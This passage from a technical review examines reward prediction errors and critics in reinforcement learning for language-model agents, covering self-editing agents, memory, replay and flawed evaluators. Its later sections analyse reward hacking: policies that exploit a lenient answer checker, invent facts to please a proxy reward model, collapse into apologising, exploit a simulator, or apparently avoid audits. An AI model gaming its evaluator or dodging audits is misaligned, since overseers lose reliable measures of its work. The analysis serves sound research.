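| Accuracy before revision | Repaired, per 1,000 | Broken, per 1,000 | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 140 | 50 | 59.0% |
| 80% | 56 | 80 | 77.6% |
| 95% | 14 | 95 | 86.9% |

Checking every step creates more opportunities for false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, and these errors are independent, it will flag 33% of correct 20-step answers. Tyen and colleagues found that models were considerably more likely to report mistakes in error-free solutions when they judged each step instead of the whole solution at once.

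Compared with random cuts alone, REWIND repaired an average of 46 answers out of 500 and broke 21. The baseline had about 363 correct answers and 137 wrong ones, so REWIND repaired 34% of the wrong answers and broke 6% of the correct ones. At these rates, it would add roughly 2 points to a set that was 80% correct, but would lower accuracy on any set above roughly 85%. Some of these changes would also occur between two runs of the same method, and a stronger model's errors would probably be harder to repair.

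A system can limit the damage by comparing the old and new endings before replacing the old one. REWIND compares them using the model's own probabilities, so a wrong answer can still replace a correct one if the model is confident in it.

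## Can a surprising outcome tell an agent what to learn?

An agent can compare an outcome with its earlier prediction. In PPO, the resulting error changes the model's parameters. Other systems use the error to rewrite a program, correct a memory or choose training examples. What an agent can learn from the error depends on what it predicted. An error in predicting a user's reply, for example, may have nothing to do with reward.

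### Forecasting the effect of a change

Xie, Xu and Jiang (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, studied agents that improve by rewriting their own code. They built on HyperAgents, a system in which a task agent solves problems and a meta agent edits both the task agent and itself. The underlying language models stay fixed. In each of 40 generations, the meta agent edits a copy of an earlier version, and the system tests the result and adds it to an archive.

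Xie and colleagues added a forecaster, which is also a program that prompts a fixed language model. It reads the proposed edit and past results, then predicts what will happen on each test task. For coding, it gives probabilities for four outcomes: the agent's patch passes the tests, the patch fails, the agent produces no patch, or the run doesn't finish. The average probability of passing is the predicted score ŷ. The meta agent revises its draft once if

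ŷ − b < y_parent

Here y_parent is the measured score of the version being edited, and b is the forecaster's average past error (prediction minus outcome). Suppose the parent solves 30% of the tasks, the forecast for the draft is 36%, and past forecasts were 10 points too high on average. The corrected forecast is 26%, below the parent's 30%, so the meta agent receives the task-by-task forecast and revises the draft. The system then forecasts the final edit and tests it, however low the forecast is.

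The observed score minus the predicted one is a reward prediction error for a whole edit. PPO would use this error to update both the actor and the critic, but here it updates only the forecaster. Each error adjusts b, and every five generations the meta agent studies the accumulated errors and rewrites the forecaster's code and instructions. The new forecaster replaces the old one only if it predicts the next five sets of task outcomes better and its error on the overall scores is no larger, after removing each forecaster's average bias.

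On coding tasks, the new forecaster made better task predictions than the original in 19 of 28 comparisons. If both were equally good and the comparisons were independent, a result at least this favourable would occur about 4% of the time. One update added code to calculate how often earlier agents had solved each task. For an edit that failed one exercise, the updated forecaster predicted a 32% chance of success, compared with the original's 57%.

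The next table gives the coding results. The "best score so far" is the highest score found up to each generation, averaged over the run. The last column includes both editing and testing.

| Version | Best score so far | Average score of new agents | Tokens per run (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperAgents, no extra revision | 21.0% | 17.0% | 49 |
| Revises every draft, no forecast | 26.2% | 29.3% | 139 |
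| Revises selected drafts, frozen forecaster | 27.9% | 28.3% | 135 |
| Revises selected drafts, updated forecaster | 30.6% | 29.5% | 170 |
| Revises every draft, updated forecaster | 28.9% | 36.5% | 208 |

A second look without any forecast achieves more than half of the full method's gain in the best score and nearly all of its gain in the average score. Scores are medians over five runs.

Updating the forecaster instead of freezing it raised the best score by 2.7 points, but the 95% interval runs from −3.3 to 7.6. With equal token budgets, the difference shrinks to 0.9 points (−4.7 to 2.6). Learning from prediction errors probably improved the forecasts, but the experiment doesn't establish that it improved the agents.

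The selective version made a median of 27 extra revision passes per run, compared with 40 when the meta agent revised every draft, and used 18% fewer tokens. Its 1.7-point lead in the best score is also uncertain (−14.2 to 5.5), and revising every draft produced better agents on average. Xie and colleagues didn't test revising 27 drafts chosen at random, which would show whether the forecasts identify the drafts that most need work.

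One published example shows how hard it is to isolate the forecast's contribution. A draft contained a syntax error, and the forecaster gave a probability of 0.88 that runs would not finish. The meta agent then fixed the error. But it had already noticed the error and run out of tool calls, so the extra pass may have helped simply by allowing more calls.

The full method compares more favourably with plain HyperAgents. With equal token budgets, its best score so far was 10.9% higher in relative terms. On 166 new coding tasks, its selected agents gained 13.3 points over the starting agent, compared with 5.4 for HyperAgents.

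*CaliMem* (2026) uses prediction errors to correct an agent's written beliefs. Before each test, the agent predicts a score and records which claims in its memory support the prediction. Suppose the agent predicts that a change will raise the score from 60 to 70, but the score only rises to 62. The change added 2 points, but the prediction error is −8, so the agent should keep the change and weaken the claims. The agent itself decides how much to revise them. The paper cautions that a correct prediction doesn't confirm every claim behind it.

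### Rewarding an agent for judging its own result

An agent often sees evidence about its success before it receives a reward. Zhu (2026), in *Closing the Reflection Gap*, trained models to write database queries. The model sees the query's results or an error message, then predicts whether its answer is correct (s = 1) or wrong (s = 0). The evaluator issues the actual reward r, also 1 or 0, and training uses

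r̃ = r + α if s = r, and r̃ = r otherwise

The bonus α is 0.1 for the first two-thirds of training and 0 after that. It rewards a small squared prediction error, as GenAC does for its critic. But with only two possible predictions, the model gets the largest expected bonus by predicting success whenever its chance of success is above one half.

Suppose a group contains one attempt of each kind. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

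| Outcome | Model's judgement | Reward with bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.1 | +0.55 |
| Correct | Wrong | 1.0 | +0.45 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.1 | −0.45 |
| Wrong | Correct | 0 | −0.55 |

An admitted failure still has a negative advantage here, but a less negative one than an unadmitted failure. If every attempt fails, ordinary GRPO provides no learning signal, while this version favours the attempts that admit failure. Dividing by the standard deviation then makes those advantages as large as usual, even though α is small.

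Zhu argues that rewarding only the outcome teaches models to suppress honest reports of failure, because those reports appear in answers with negative advantages. That explanation seems wrong when the model makes only one query, because the reward is already determined when the model makes its judgement. By the baseline proof, the average update to that judgement is then zero. Training on outcomes alone therefore leaves the judgement untrained, which is still a good reason to add a bonus. When the model can try several queries, its judgement may also affect whether it continues, which complicates the argument.

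These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model that could make up to six queries:

| Measure | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68.7% | 75.1% | 76.5% |
| Correct judgements | 73.1% | 76.2% | 77.8% |
| Correct, among answers judged wrong | 54.3% | 44.4% | 7.7% |
| Wrong, among answers judged correct | 25.0% | 22.8% | 22.4% |

A model that always predicted success would have judged correctly 76.5% of the time, only 1.3 points less than the trained model, so the fall from 44.4% to 7.7% is less dramatic than it looks. The bonus made the model's reports of failure more reliable mainly by making them rarer. The published averages imply that the trained model judged only about 1.5% of its answers wrong and caught roughly 6% of its errors, compared with at least 13% under ordinary GRPO.

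A 3-billion-parameter model that made a single query improved more clearly. With a constant bonus, it caught 30% of its errors, compared with 26% under GRPO, and nearly 99% of its reports of failure were correct, compared with 76%.

Zhu also continued training with the model's own judgement as the only reward. Accuracy rose from 67.1% to 69.9% when this training started from a partly trained version with the bonus, but only from 68.3% to 68.8% when it started from a GRPO version. The second gain was smaller because the GRPO model soon judged nearly every answer correct, so the reward provided almost no useful signal.

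### Reflecting on an unexpected reply

In *SAMULE* (Ge, Romeo and colleagues, 2025), an agent predicts the user's reply before each turn of a conversation. If a language model finds that the actual reply differs significantly from the prediction, the agent writes a reflection on the conversation so far and uses it in later turns.

Suppose the agent offers a refund and predicts that the customer will accept, but the customer asks for an exchange. The mismatch suggests that the agent misunderstood the request. If the customer instead accepted more readily than predicted, that would also be a mismatch, but the agent would have nothing to correct. Comparing the predicted reply with the actual one measures how surprising the reply was, not whether the outcome was better or worse than expected.

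Ge and colleagues tested the method on Tau-bench, which simulates customer service. The table gives the share of tasks completed:

| Method | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no added reflection | 64.9% | 46.4% |
| Reflexion | 69.8% | 48.5% |
| SAMULE | 76.0% | 55.3% |

SAMULE also trains a separate model to write reflections from many earlier failures, so the gain can't be credited to the surprise trigger. A direct test would keep the same reflections but trigger them at random turns or at every turn.

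### Is D-MEM's signal a reward prediction error?

Song and Xin (2026), in *D-MEM*, use surprise to decide what an agent should remember. An existing system, A-MEM, reorganises its memory after every message, which uses a lot of tokens. D-MEM gives each message a score and takes one of three actions: it skips messages below 0.3, stores those from 0.3 to 0.7, and reorganises related memories for those at 0.7 or above. Song and Xin call the score a reward prediction error and compare it to dopamine:

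score = min(1, utility × (surprise + 0.4))

The score is zero if the utility falls below a threshold. A language model sets the utility by judging how long the information will remain relevant. Surprise depends on the cosine similarity between the message and the closest memory, which is high when their topics are alike:

surprise = σ((μ − similarity) / sd)

Here μ and sd are the average and standard deviation of recent similarities, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. These are invented examples:

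| Message | Utility | Surprise | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks, sounds good" | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | Skip |
| "I still work at the bank" | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Store |
| "I'm moving to Berlin" | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Reorganise |
| "I've stopped eating steak" | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.60 | Store |

D-MEM's score isn't a reward prediction error as defined here, because D-MEM neither predicts nor observes a reward. Utility is an estimate of future usefulness that the system never checks against what happens. The score also can't be negative, whereas dopamine neurons fire less when expected juice fails to arrive. Even a completely expected message can have a positive score, because the formula adds 0.4 to surprise.

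Song and Xin want contradictions to trigger reorganisation, but the last example in the table shows why they may not. A message that contradicts a memory is usually similar to it because both are about the same topic. If its similarity is one standard deviation above average, its surprise is 0.27. Even with the maximum utility of 1, its score would be only 0.67, too low to update the old memory.

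On conversations with added small talk, D-MEM used 319,000 tokens against A-MEM's 1,648,000, and scored 0.369 against 0.336 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers. But it skipped a larger share of the real messages (53.9%) than of the added small talk (43.2%). On the original conversations, it scored lower than A-MEM on questions about a single fact (21.6% against 44.7%) but higher on questions that combine several facts (42.7% against 27.0%). D-MEM also adds keyword search and keeps recent skipped messages in a buffer, so the scoring rule isn't the only difference between the systems.

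Other memory systems use prediction errors about content without calling them reward. *What Deserves Memory* (2025) treats predictable information as redundant and keeps what the system failed to predict. *Worth Remembering* (2026) uses surprise to decide when a robot should store detailed visual information. Selecting memories by surprise makes sense for saving space, but it can keep useless details and discard expected ones that turn out to be essential later.

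### Do language models react to surprise as people do?

*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) compared 110 people with the language models GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash as they chose repeatedly between two options. In one task, option A always paid 0, while option B paid 1 in 90% of rounds and −10 in the rest. After every round, participants saw what both options had paid.

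People became more likely to switch after a rare outcome, even when it confirmed their last choice. Among those who had just chosen the safe option, 58% switched to the risky one after seeing it lose 10, compared with 48% after seeing it win 1. Psychologists call this "surprise triggers change". Horowitz and Plonsky report that the models showed no such effect, but they don't publish the models' figures. The models mostly chose whichever option had just paid more. Across tasks, this rule matched 78–91% of the models' choices and 67% of people's.

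Moving towards an option because it has just lost heavily is hardly good learning, so the missing effect isn't a fault in itself. The models' reliance on the last round is more concerning. It corresponds to a learning rate near 1 in the Q-learning rule, at which each outcome largely overwrites what was learned from earlier ones. Providing the full history in every prompt reduced this reliance only slightly.

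Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that language models have no expectations about outcomes. The earlier study of Llama is evidence against this as a general claim, because it found internal features that tracked TD errors and affected the model's choices. Both models in the behavioural study are also old and small by 2026 standards.

More recent agents can also fail to act on unexpected information. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions in agents' working environments. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. In over 90% of attempts on AppWorld, agents saw documentation for a command that returns the solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. An agent might also not use a solution because it has learned not to cheat, so a better test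 would use surprising information that is clearly legitimate.

In small models, recording a failure can even make the same failure more likely. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on calls to software tools. For a failed call a in context C, the measure was

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, failed call, error message)

G should be positive if the error message discourages the call. It was about −1 per token for all six models, meaning that the error message multiplied the odds of each token in the call by about 2.8. When the model could choose from only four calls, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

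To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement. The call's presence in the transcript accounted for 83% of the effect, so the models were mainly copying text. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. An instruction not to repeat failed calls made almost no difference to this measure.

In a further test, a 0.5-billion-parameter model chose its own actions:

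| Treatment of failed calls | Repeats among failed calls | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and error message | 31% | 42% |
| Delete both | 80% | 33% |
| Replace the call with a description | 16% | 33% |
| Keep both, but block exact repeats | 8% | 42% |

Deleting the failure made repetition much worse. The model always chose its most likely token, so it produced the same call when given the same text as before. Blocking repeats stopped the repetition but didn't help the model solve more tasks, so a model can avoid a failed action without learning a better one. Larger models within each family were less prone to repeat, and Gumaan warns against extrapolating to models far beyond 1.7 billion parameters.

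### Choosing training examples by prediction error

Developers can also use surprise to decide what a model should practise. In prioritized experience replay, a system stores past experiences and reuses those with large TD errors more often. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard rule for the probability of choosing experience i:

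P(i) = p_i^α / Σ_k p_k^α, with p_i = |δ_i| + ε

δ_i is the TD error, and the small constant ε keeps every experience available. At α = 0, all experiences are equally likely. At α = 1, an experience with an error of 0.9 is about nine times as likely as one with an error of 0.1. The system gives frequently chosen experiences smaller updates to correct for this uneven sampling.

The method is harder to use with language models because stored errors go out of date. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) notes that the policy changes quickly, and that updating a group-based advantage requires regenerating the whole group. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* calls the choice of which old attempts to replay an open question.

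Many systems choose which prompts to train on and generate new answers to them. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) ranks problems using the advantages from earlier groups of answers. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) trains a small predictor alongside the policy and removes prompts that the policy will probably always or never solve. In *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025), choosing prompts by predicted difficulty made training on Countdown 1.8 times as fast as choosing them at random.

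These methods generally prioritize prompts with a success rate p near one half. Even if a critic predicts p exactly, its average absolute error is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and 0.095 when p is 0.05. So a large error doesn't mean the critic has more to learn, though it may mean the policy does, because different answers led to different rewards.

### When surprise is only noise

Suppose a model solves the divisibility problem half the time and guesses a coin toss correctly half the time. An exact critic predicts 0.5 for both, and every attempt gives an error of +0.5 or −0.5. On the divisibility problem, success depends on what the model writes, so training can favour the answers that remove the overlap. Nothing the model writes changes its chance of guessing the coin toss correctly, so the average update there is zero. But a system that selects prompts by the size of the error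 would keep choosing the coin toss indefinitely.

With a fixed prompt and an exact answer checker, all the variation in reward comes from the model's own choices, so this problem hardly arises. It is more serious for agents, because their environment can also affect the reward. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) gives the example of a web page that loads late because of a slow network. A test that passes or fails at random also adds variation the agent didn't cause, and could make a useless task look ideally difficult.

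Repeating the same action from the same state can help show whether a surprising outcome came from chance or from a good action. Errors caused by chance average out, while a good action keeps a positive advantage. Developers could also track whether the model improves with practice on each task and stop choosing tasks where it doesn't. Both checks require more attempts, so selecting examples saves less computation.

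A poor critic creates another kind of false surprise. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026), which studies agents that learn from images, notes that small changes in an image or action can greatly change the predicted value, even in situations the agent has already learned well. It describes a method, LA3P, that trains the critic on experiences with large TD errors and the policy on those with small ones. The critic can then correct its largest mistakes without the policy learning from them first.

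## What if the critic learns from a flawed evaluator?

A critic's prediction can differ from a sound judgement of an answer because the critic predicts the reward badly or because the reward is a bad measure of the answer. Improving the critic's predictions fixes only the first problem, and comparing them with sampled rewards can't reveal the second.

Suppose a model answers 30% of its problems correctly. The checker accepts every correct answer, but it looks for the right number anywhere in the text, so it also accepts the 10% of wrong answers that contain that number. An accurate critic predicts an average reward of 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.37. Training then reinforces listing several possible answers, until the checker accepts 80% of wrong answers.

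| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong answers that the checker accepts | 10% | 80% |
| Average reward, and an accurate critic's prediction | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Accepted answers that are wrong | 19% | 65% |

The critic's predictions are correct both times, although the model hasn't learned to solve any more problems. True success can stay at 30% if the model can't solve the other problems, because the only answers to them that earn a reward are then wrong ones that the evaluator accepts.

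An accurate critic may even speed up the exploitation. On a problem the model can't solve, the critic's value estimate might jump from 0.10 to 0.80 when the model starts listing totals. The resulting TD error of +0.70 is larger than the +0.60 for noticing the overlap in the first example. At a low λ, training would reinforce exactly the words that fool the checker.

The checker's error rate matters less than whether the policy can influence it. If the checker accepted a random 10% of wrong answers, a policy with success rate p would receive an average reward of 0.1 + 0.9p. The best policy would be the same as with a perfect checker, and the learning signal would be only a tenth weaker. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses the term "amplification" for the harmful case, in which optimisation makes a rare evaluator error common.

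### When the critic's score becomes part of the reward

As the baseline proof showed, subtracting a prediction from the reward leaves the average update unchanged. The policy still learns to maximise the evaluator's reward, including its flaws, and gains nothing by inflating the critic's prediction. Adding that prediction to the reward, however, changes the objective. If a developer added the predicted value to the reward after every step, ten unnecessary checks at a value of 0.97 each would add 9.7, far more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that such repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts or delayed endings.

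Added rewards can still be useful. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Dense Rewards from Language Model Critic*, Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) turned a language model's written criticism into rewards for individual tokens or passages. Training needed fewer samples and gave better results on sentiment control, detoxification and summarisation. But in general, the policy that earns the most added reward may not be the one the original evaluator would rate highest.

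Toryn Klassen's 2016 lecture slides illustrate the danger with a bicycle. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and a designer tries to help by adding 3 for each move towards the goal. Moving forward and then back now earns −1 + 3 − 1 = +1, so the agent earns the most by repeating this forever. The slides also cite a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle, rewarded for driving towards its goal, circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

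The solution is to charge 3 for each move away from the goal, so that going forward and back costs 2 overall. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turned this into a general rule called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

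For a whole answer with γ = 1, the intermediate potentials cancel, just as the critic's predictions do in a sum of TD errors:

Σ_t [ Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) ] = Φ(s_end) − Φ(s_prompt)

If Φ is zero at the end, the added rewards sum to −Φ(s_prompt), which nothing the model writes can change. In the first worked example, the critic's predictions were 0.25, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.97. Used as potentials, they add +0.05, +0.60 and +0.07, and then −0.97 when the answer ends, for a total of −0.25. If the critic wrongly gave some passage a value of 50, the model would gain almost 50 by writing it and lose the same amount later.

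The rule also holds from the middle of an answer. Shaping lowers Q(s, a) by the same amount, Φ(s), for every action available in s, so the ranking of those actions doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of added reward guarantees this.

Setting the critic's prediction for the finished answer to zero is an easy step to overlook. If the system skips it, the total becomes Φ(s_end) − Φ(s_prompt), and the model earns extra reward for any finished answer that the critic overrates.

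Sources differ on whether the potential may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites a 2012 proof that it may, while *Length Value Model* (2026) recommends a fixed potential because the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover a potential trained alongside the policy. The potentials cancel as long as each state's potential has the same value when added and when subtracted. A critic that stays fixed while the system scores a batch of answers meets this condition, even if it changes before the next batch.

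PPO already uses this construction. Schulman and colleagues point out that if the critic's value is the potential, the shaped reward is the TD error, and GAE is a sum of shaped rewards with an extra discount λ. At λ = 1, all of the critic's terms except the baseline cancel. Below 1, the critic's later predictions still affect the advantage estimate. This causes the bias described earlier, and the policy can learn to reach states that the critic overrates. Even with full cancellation, shaping only preserves the ranking of policies under the evaluator's reward, so if the checker accepts lists of totals, the policy with the highest reward still writes them.

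### What policies learn from flawed reward models

The classic study of this problem dates from 2022. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained weaker "proxy" models on its preferences. As they optimised harder against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives their formula for best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest:

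gold score = d₀ + d₁√K − d₂K

K measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and grows with log n. If d₁ = 1 and d₂ = 0.2, the gold score peaks at K = 6.25 and returns to its starting level at K = 25.

Collecting more preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement from M comparisons that is roughly proportional to √min(log M, K). In their theory, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit by only about 40%. Their measurements fit this form well, though log M fits almost as well for the smallest proxy. They selected among answers from a fixed model, so the experiments don't show how a policy changes during training.

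In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies and compared two proxy reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Each proxy agreed with held-out gold preferences 79.8% of the time. Between 41% and 66% of the policies' gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. The gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing, which the researchers attribute to the penalty for moving away from the original model.

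The two proxies were equally accurate but led to opposite habits. The researchers ran one test with questions about studies, laws and companies that don't exist, and another with ordinary factual questions.

| Policy | Proxy used in training | Invents details about things that don't exist | Leaves factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 83% | 10% |
| Llama | None yet | 95% | 21% |
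| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to specific claims stated confidently, while the Llama proxy gave higher scores to answers that seemed diligent, such as those explaining how to look something up. Neither proxy checked facts. An evaluator's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what a policy will learn from it.

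Both proxies also failed to penalise answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion. These answers didn't become more common during training, apparently because neither proxy scored them higher than other answers. The case resembles the checker that accepts errors at random, since training doesn't push the policy towards an error that the evaluator merely fails to penalise.

Other recent experiments show the gold score falling. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that when a medical model was rewarded using a list of written criteria, its score on a different benchmark peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training measure kept rising to 72%. The equivalent science score fell 22 points from its peak. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a policy that apologised until training collapsed, because the reward model scored apologies too highly.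 In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model became wordier and cited more sources but stopped committing to answers, because its evaluator didn't penalise abstention.

These results are compatible with the plateau in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues penalized drift and tested on prompts from the same source as the training prompts, whereas the falls in *Rubric Dropout* appeared on a different benchmark. Their gold standard was also an average of two reward models, so it could miss any flaw that those models shared with the proxies.

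### False successes in simulated environments

Agents can practise in a simulator instead of on real websites, but the simulator's mistakes then become mistakes in the reward. *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures how such mistakes affect training with GRPO. The task was WebShop, a test environment where an agent succeeds by buying an item that meets every requirement. A language model simulated the pages and judged each purchase. The researchers then replayed 9,216 attempts in the real WebShop program to find the simulator's errors.

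The simulator mislabelled between 4.4% and 14.0% of attempts, depending on the policy. To see how one wrong label spreads, take eight attempts with two real successes, and suppose the simulator marks a third as successful. If GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

| Attempt | Correct labels | With one false success |
|---|---|---|
| Each real success | +0.75 | +0.625 |
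| The false success | −0.25 | +0.625 |
| Each other failure | −0.25 | −0.375 |

Mao and colleagues define advantage error as the average absolute change in a group's advantages when they correct its labels. Correcting only the false successes removed 72.2–89.5% of this error, while correcting only the false failures removed 9.2–25.4%. While a policy was training in the simulator, its false successes rose from 37 per 1,024 attempts at update 30 to 131 at update 75, but its false failures stayed between 8 and 12. One would expect this pattern if the policy was learning to exploit the simulator.

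False successes seem to matter more because they are more common. At update 75, correcting 131 false successes removed 89.5% of the advantage error, an average of 0.68% per label. Correcting 12 false failures removed 9.2%, an average of 0.77% per label. In ALFWorld, a text-based environment with household tasks, 2,560 replayed attempts included 97 false failures and 45 false successes. False failures probably caused most of the advantage error there, so a developer should measure how common each error is before deciding which labels to check.

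Correcting rewards also improved the policy. In otherwise matched WebShop runs, the policy succeeded on 45.0% of tasks with no corrections, 52.5% with false failures corrected and 60.5% with false successes corrected, where each corrected run applied corrections to half the groups. Correcting both gave 55.0%, which is hard to explain except as chance. Each figure comes from one run tested on 200 tasks, so its standard error is about 3.5 points, not counting variation between runs.

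The study used no critic. Adding one would change how the simulator's errors spread. If the simulator wrongly marks all eight attempts as successful, GRPO's advantages are zero and the mistake does no harm. A critic predicting a reward of 0.37 would give each attempt an advantage of +0.63 and reinforce all eight. But with a critic, a single false success wouldn't immediately lower the advantages of the other attempts in its group.

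Real checks are expensive, so Mao and colleagues check only the groups whose advantages are likely to change most. They choose these groups using a small classifier that estimates each attempt's chance of real success. Across three runs from scratch, this raised success by 2.5 to 3.0 points over checking random groups. In a separate comparison on 500 held-out tasks, the gain was 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 5.4.

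Wang and colleagues found no such benefit. Auditing the answers with the most suspicious proxy scores worked about as well per audit as checking answers at random. They also found a small excess of answers just below the audit threshold, which may be a sign that the policy was learning to avoid audits. Frequent checks with mild penalties worked better than rare checks with severe ones. The two studies chose their targets differently, so both findings could hold.

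### Can a critic filter out bad rewards?

In *VRPO*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) argue that a strong critic can correct a noisy reward. They add two constraints to PPO's critic. The first, an information bottleneck, makes the critic compress the text into a noisy summary before predicting a value, which should discard irrelevant details. The second adds a frozen language-model output layer and trains the critic to predict uncertain tokens, so that it tracks meaning as well as reward.

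They tested it on customer-service dialogues with a learned reward model. GPT-4o played the customer and scored the results. The table gives the average of three measures, starting from 85.9% before reinforcement learning:

| Method | Step 50 | Step 100 | Step 150 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.6% | 48.1% | 39.1% | 36.2% |
| PPO | 88.2% | 81.4% | 52.4% | 40.1% |
| PPO with a similarly improved reward model | 85.5% | 81.0% | 55.5% | 47.7% |
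| VRPO | 88.1% | 88.1% | 85.3% | 83.8% |

VRPO avoided the collapse but still ended about 2 points below its starting score. Its best result was no better than ordinary PPO's at step 50, so stopping PPO early would have worked equally well. The collapsing policies wrote much longer answers, while VRPO's answers stayed about the same length.

A critic can limit this kind of exploitation only if the policy relies on its predictions. At λ = 1, a reward for length reaches every token in full, whatever the critic predicts. Below 1, a critic that hasn't learned the length bonus can keep much of it from reaching earlier tokens. This protection is risky because it depends on the critic predicting the flawed reward badly, and such a critic may also miss something the reward gets right.

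Zhu and colleagues report that their critic's explained variance rose during training, but they measured it against GAE returns, which are calculated from the critic's own predictions and the flawed reward. A better test would compare the critic's predictions with human judgements of how the dialogues turned out.

Another experiment trained models on mathematics and science questions, using each model's own majority vote as the answer key. With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 34.6% before training, 34.6% with PPO, 36.6% with Dr. GRPO and 38.1% with VRPO. With a weaker model, VRPO led Dr. GRPO by 1.4 points, but three more correct answers on the 30-problem AIME 2024 would produce a lead of that size. Dr. GRPO has no critic and still improved both starting models, so learning from noisy labels doesn't require a special critic.

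### Are human preferences a critic's values?

Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist, has proposed that critics could make it easier to give an AI good values. In *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023), he argues that human values may be much the same as values in reinforcement learning, which are estimates of future reward. On this view, someone who values freedom has a critic that responds to the concept of freedom, just as a monkey's dopamine neurons respond to a light that predicts juice.

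Herd suggests that if an AI worked this way, developers could prompt it to think about human flourishing and then directly raise the value its critic gives to the active concepts. That might be simpler than rewarding behaviour and guessing which goals the system has learned. He acknowledges that developers would still have to decide what to value, find the right concepts inside the system and stop its values from drifting. He also notes that the direct evidence comes mainly from animals making short, simple predictions.

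One commenter objects that heroin would strongly excite most people's reward system, yet they don't want to take it. The commenter attributes this aversion to a lifetime of learning in the actor, which someone who copied only the reward circuitry would miss. Herd replies that the critic also evaluates predicted consequences, such as withdrawal and a ruined life, and that it trained the actor's habits. But he concedes that if the person never thinks of those consequences, the critic may just predict that heroin will feel wonderful. A person's preference therefore depends on what the rest of the brain brings to mind as well as on the critic's values.

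Another objection is that a critic able to value any idea could reward itself for daydreaming. Herd answers that the critic can learn to tell imagination from reality, and that real rewards and punishments stay stronger. Imagining a meal, for example, does not relieve hunger. The commenter doubts that this is enough and thinks human values need a fixed basis in social and survival needs. The commenter adds that groups can also fall into rewarding one another's approval.

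Herd's proposal requires a critic that helps choose actions, as in tree search. If the critic serves only as PPO's baseline, editing it would not change the average update, and developers usually discard it after training. Even in a system that plans with its critic, further training on the original reward would tend to undo the edit, because the critic would again learn to predict the evaluator's rewards.
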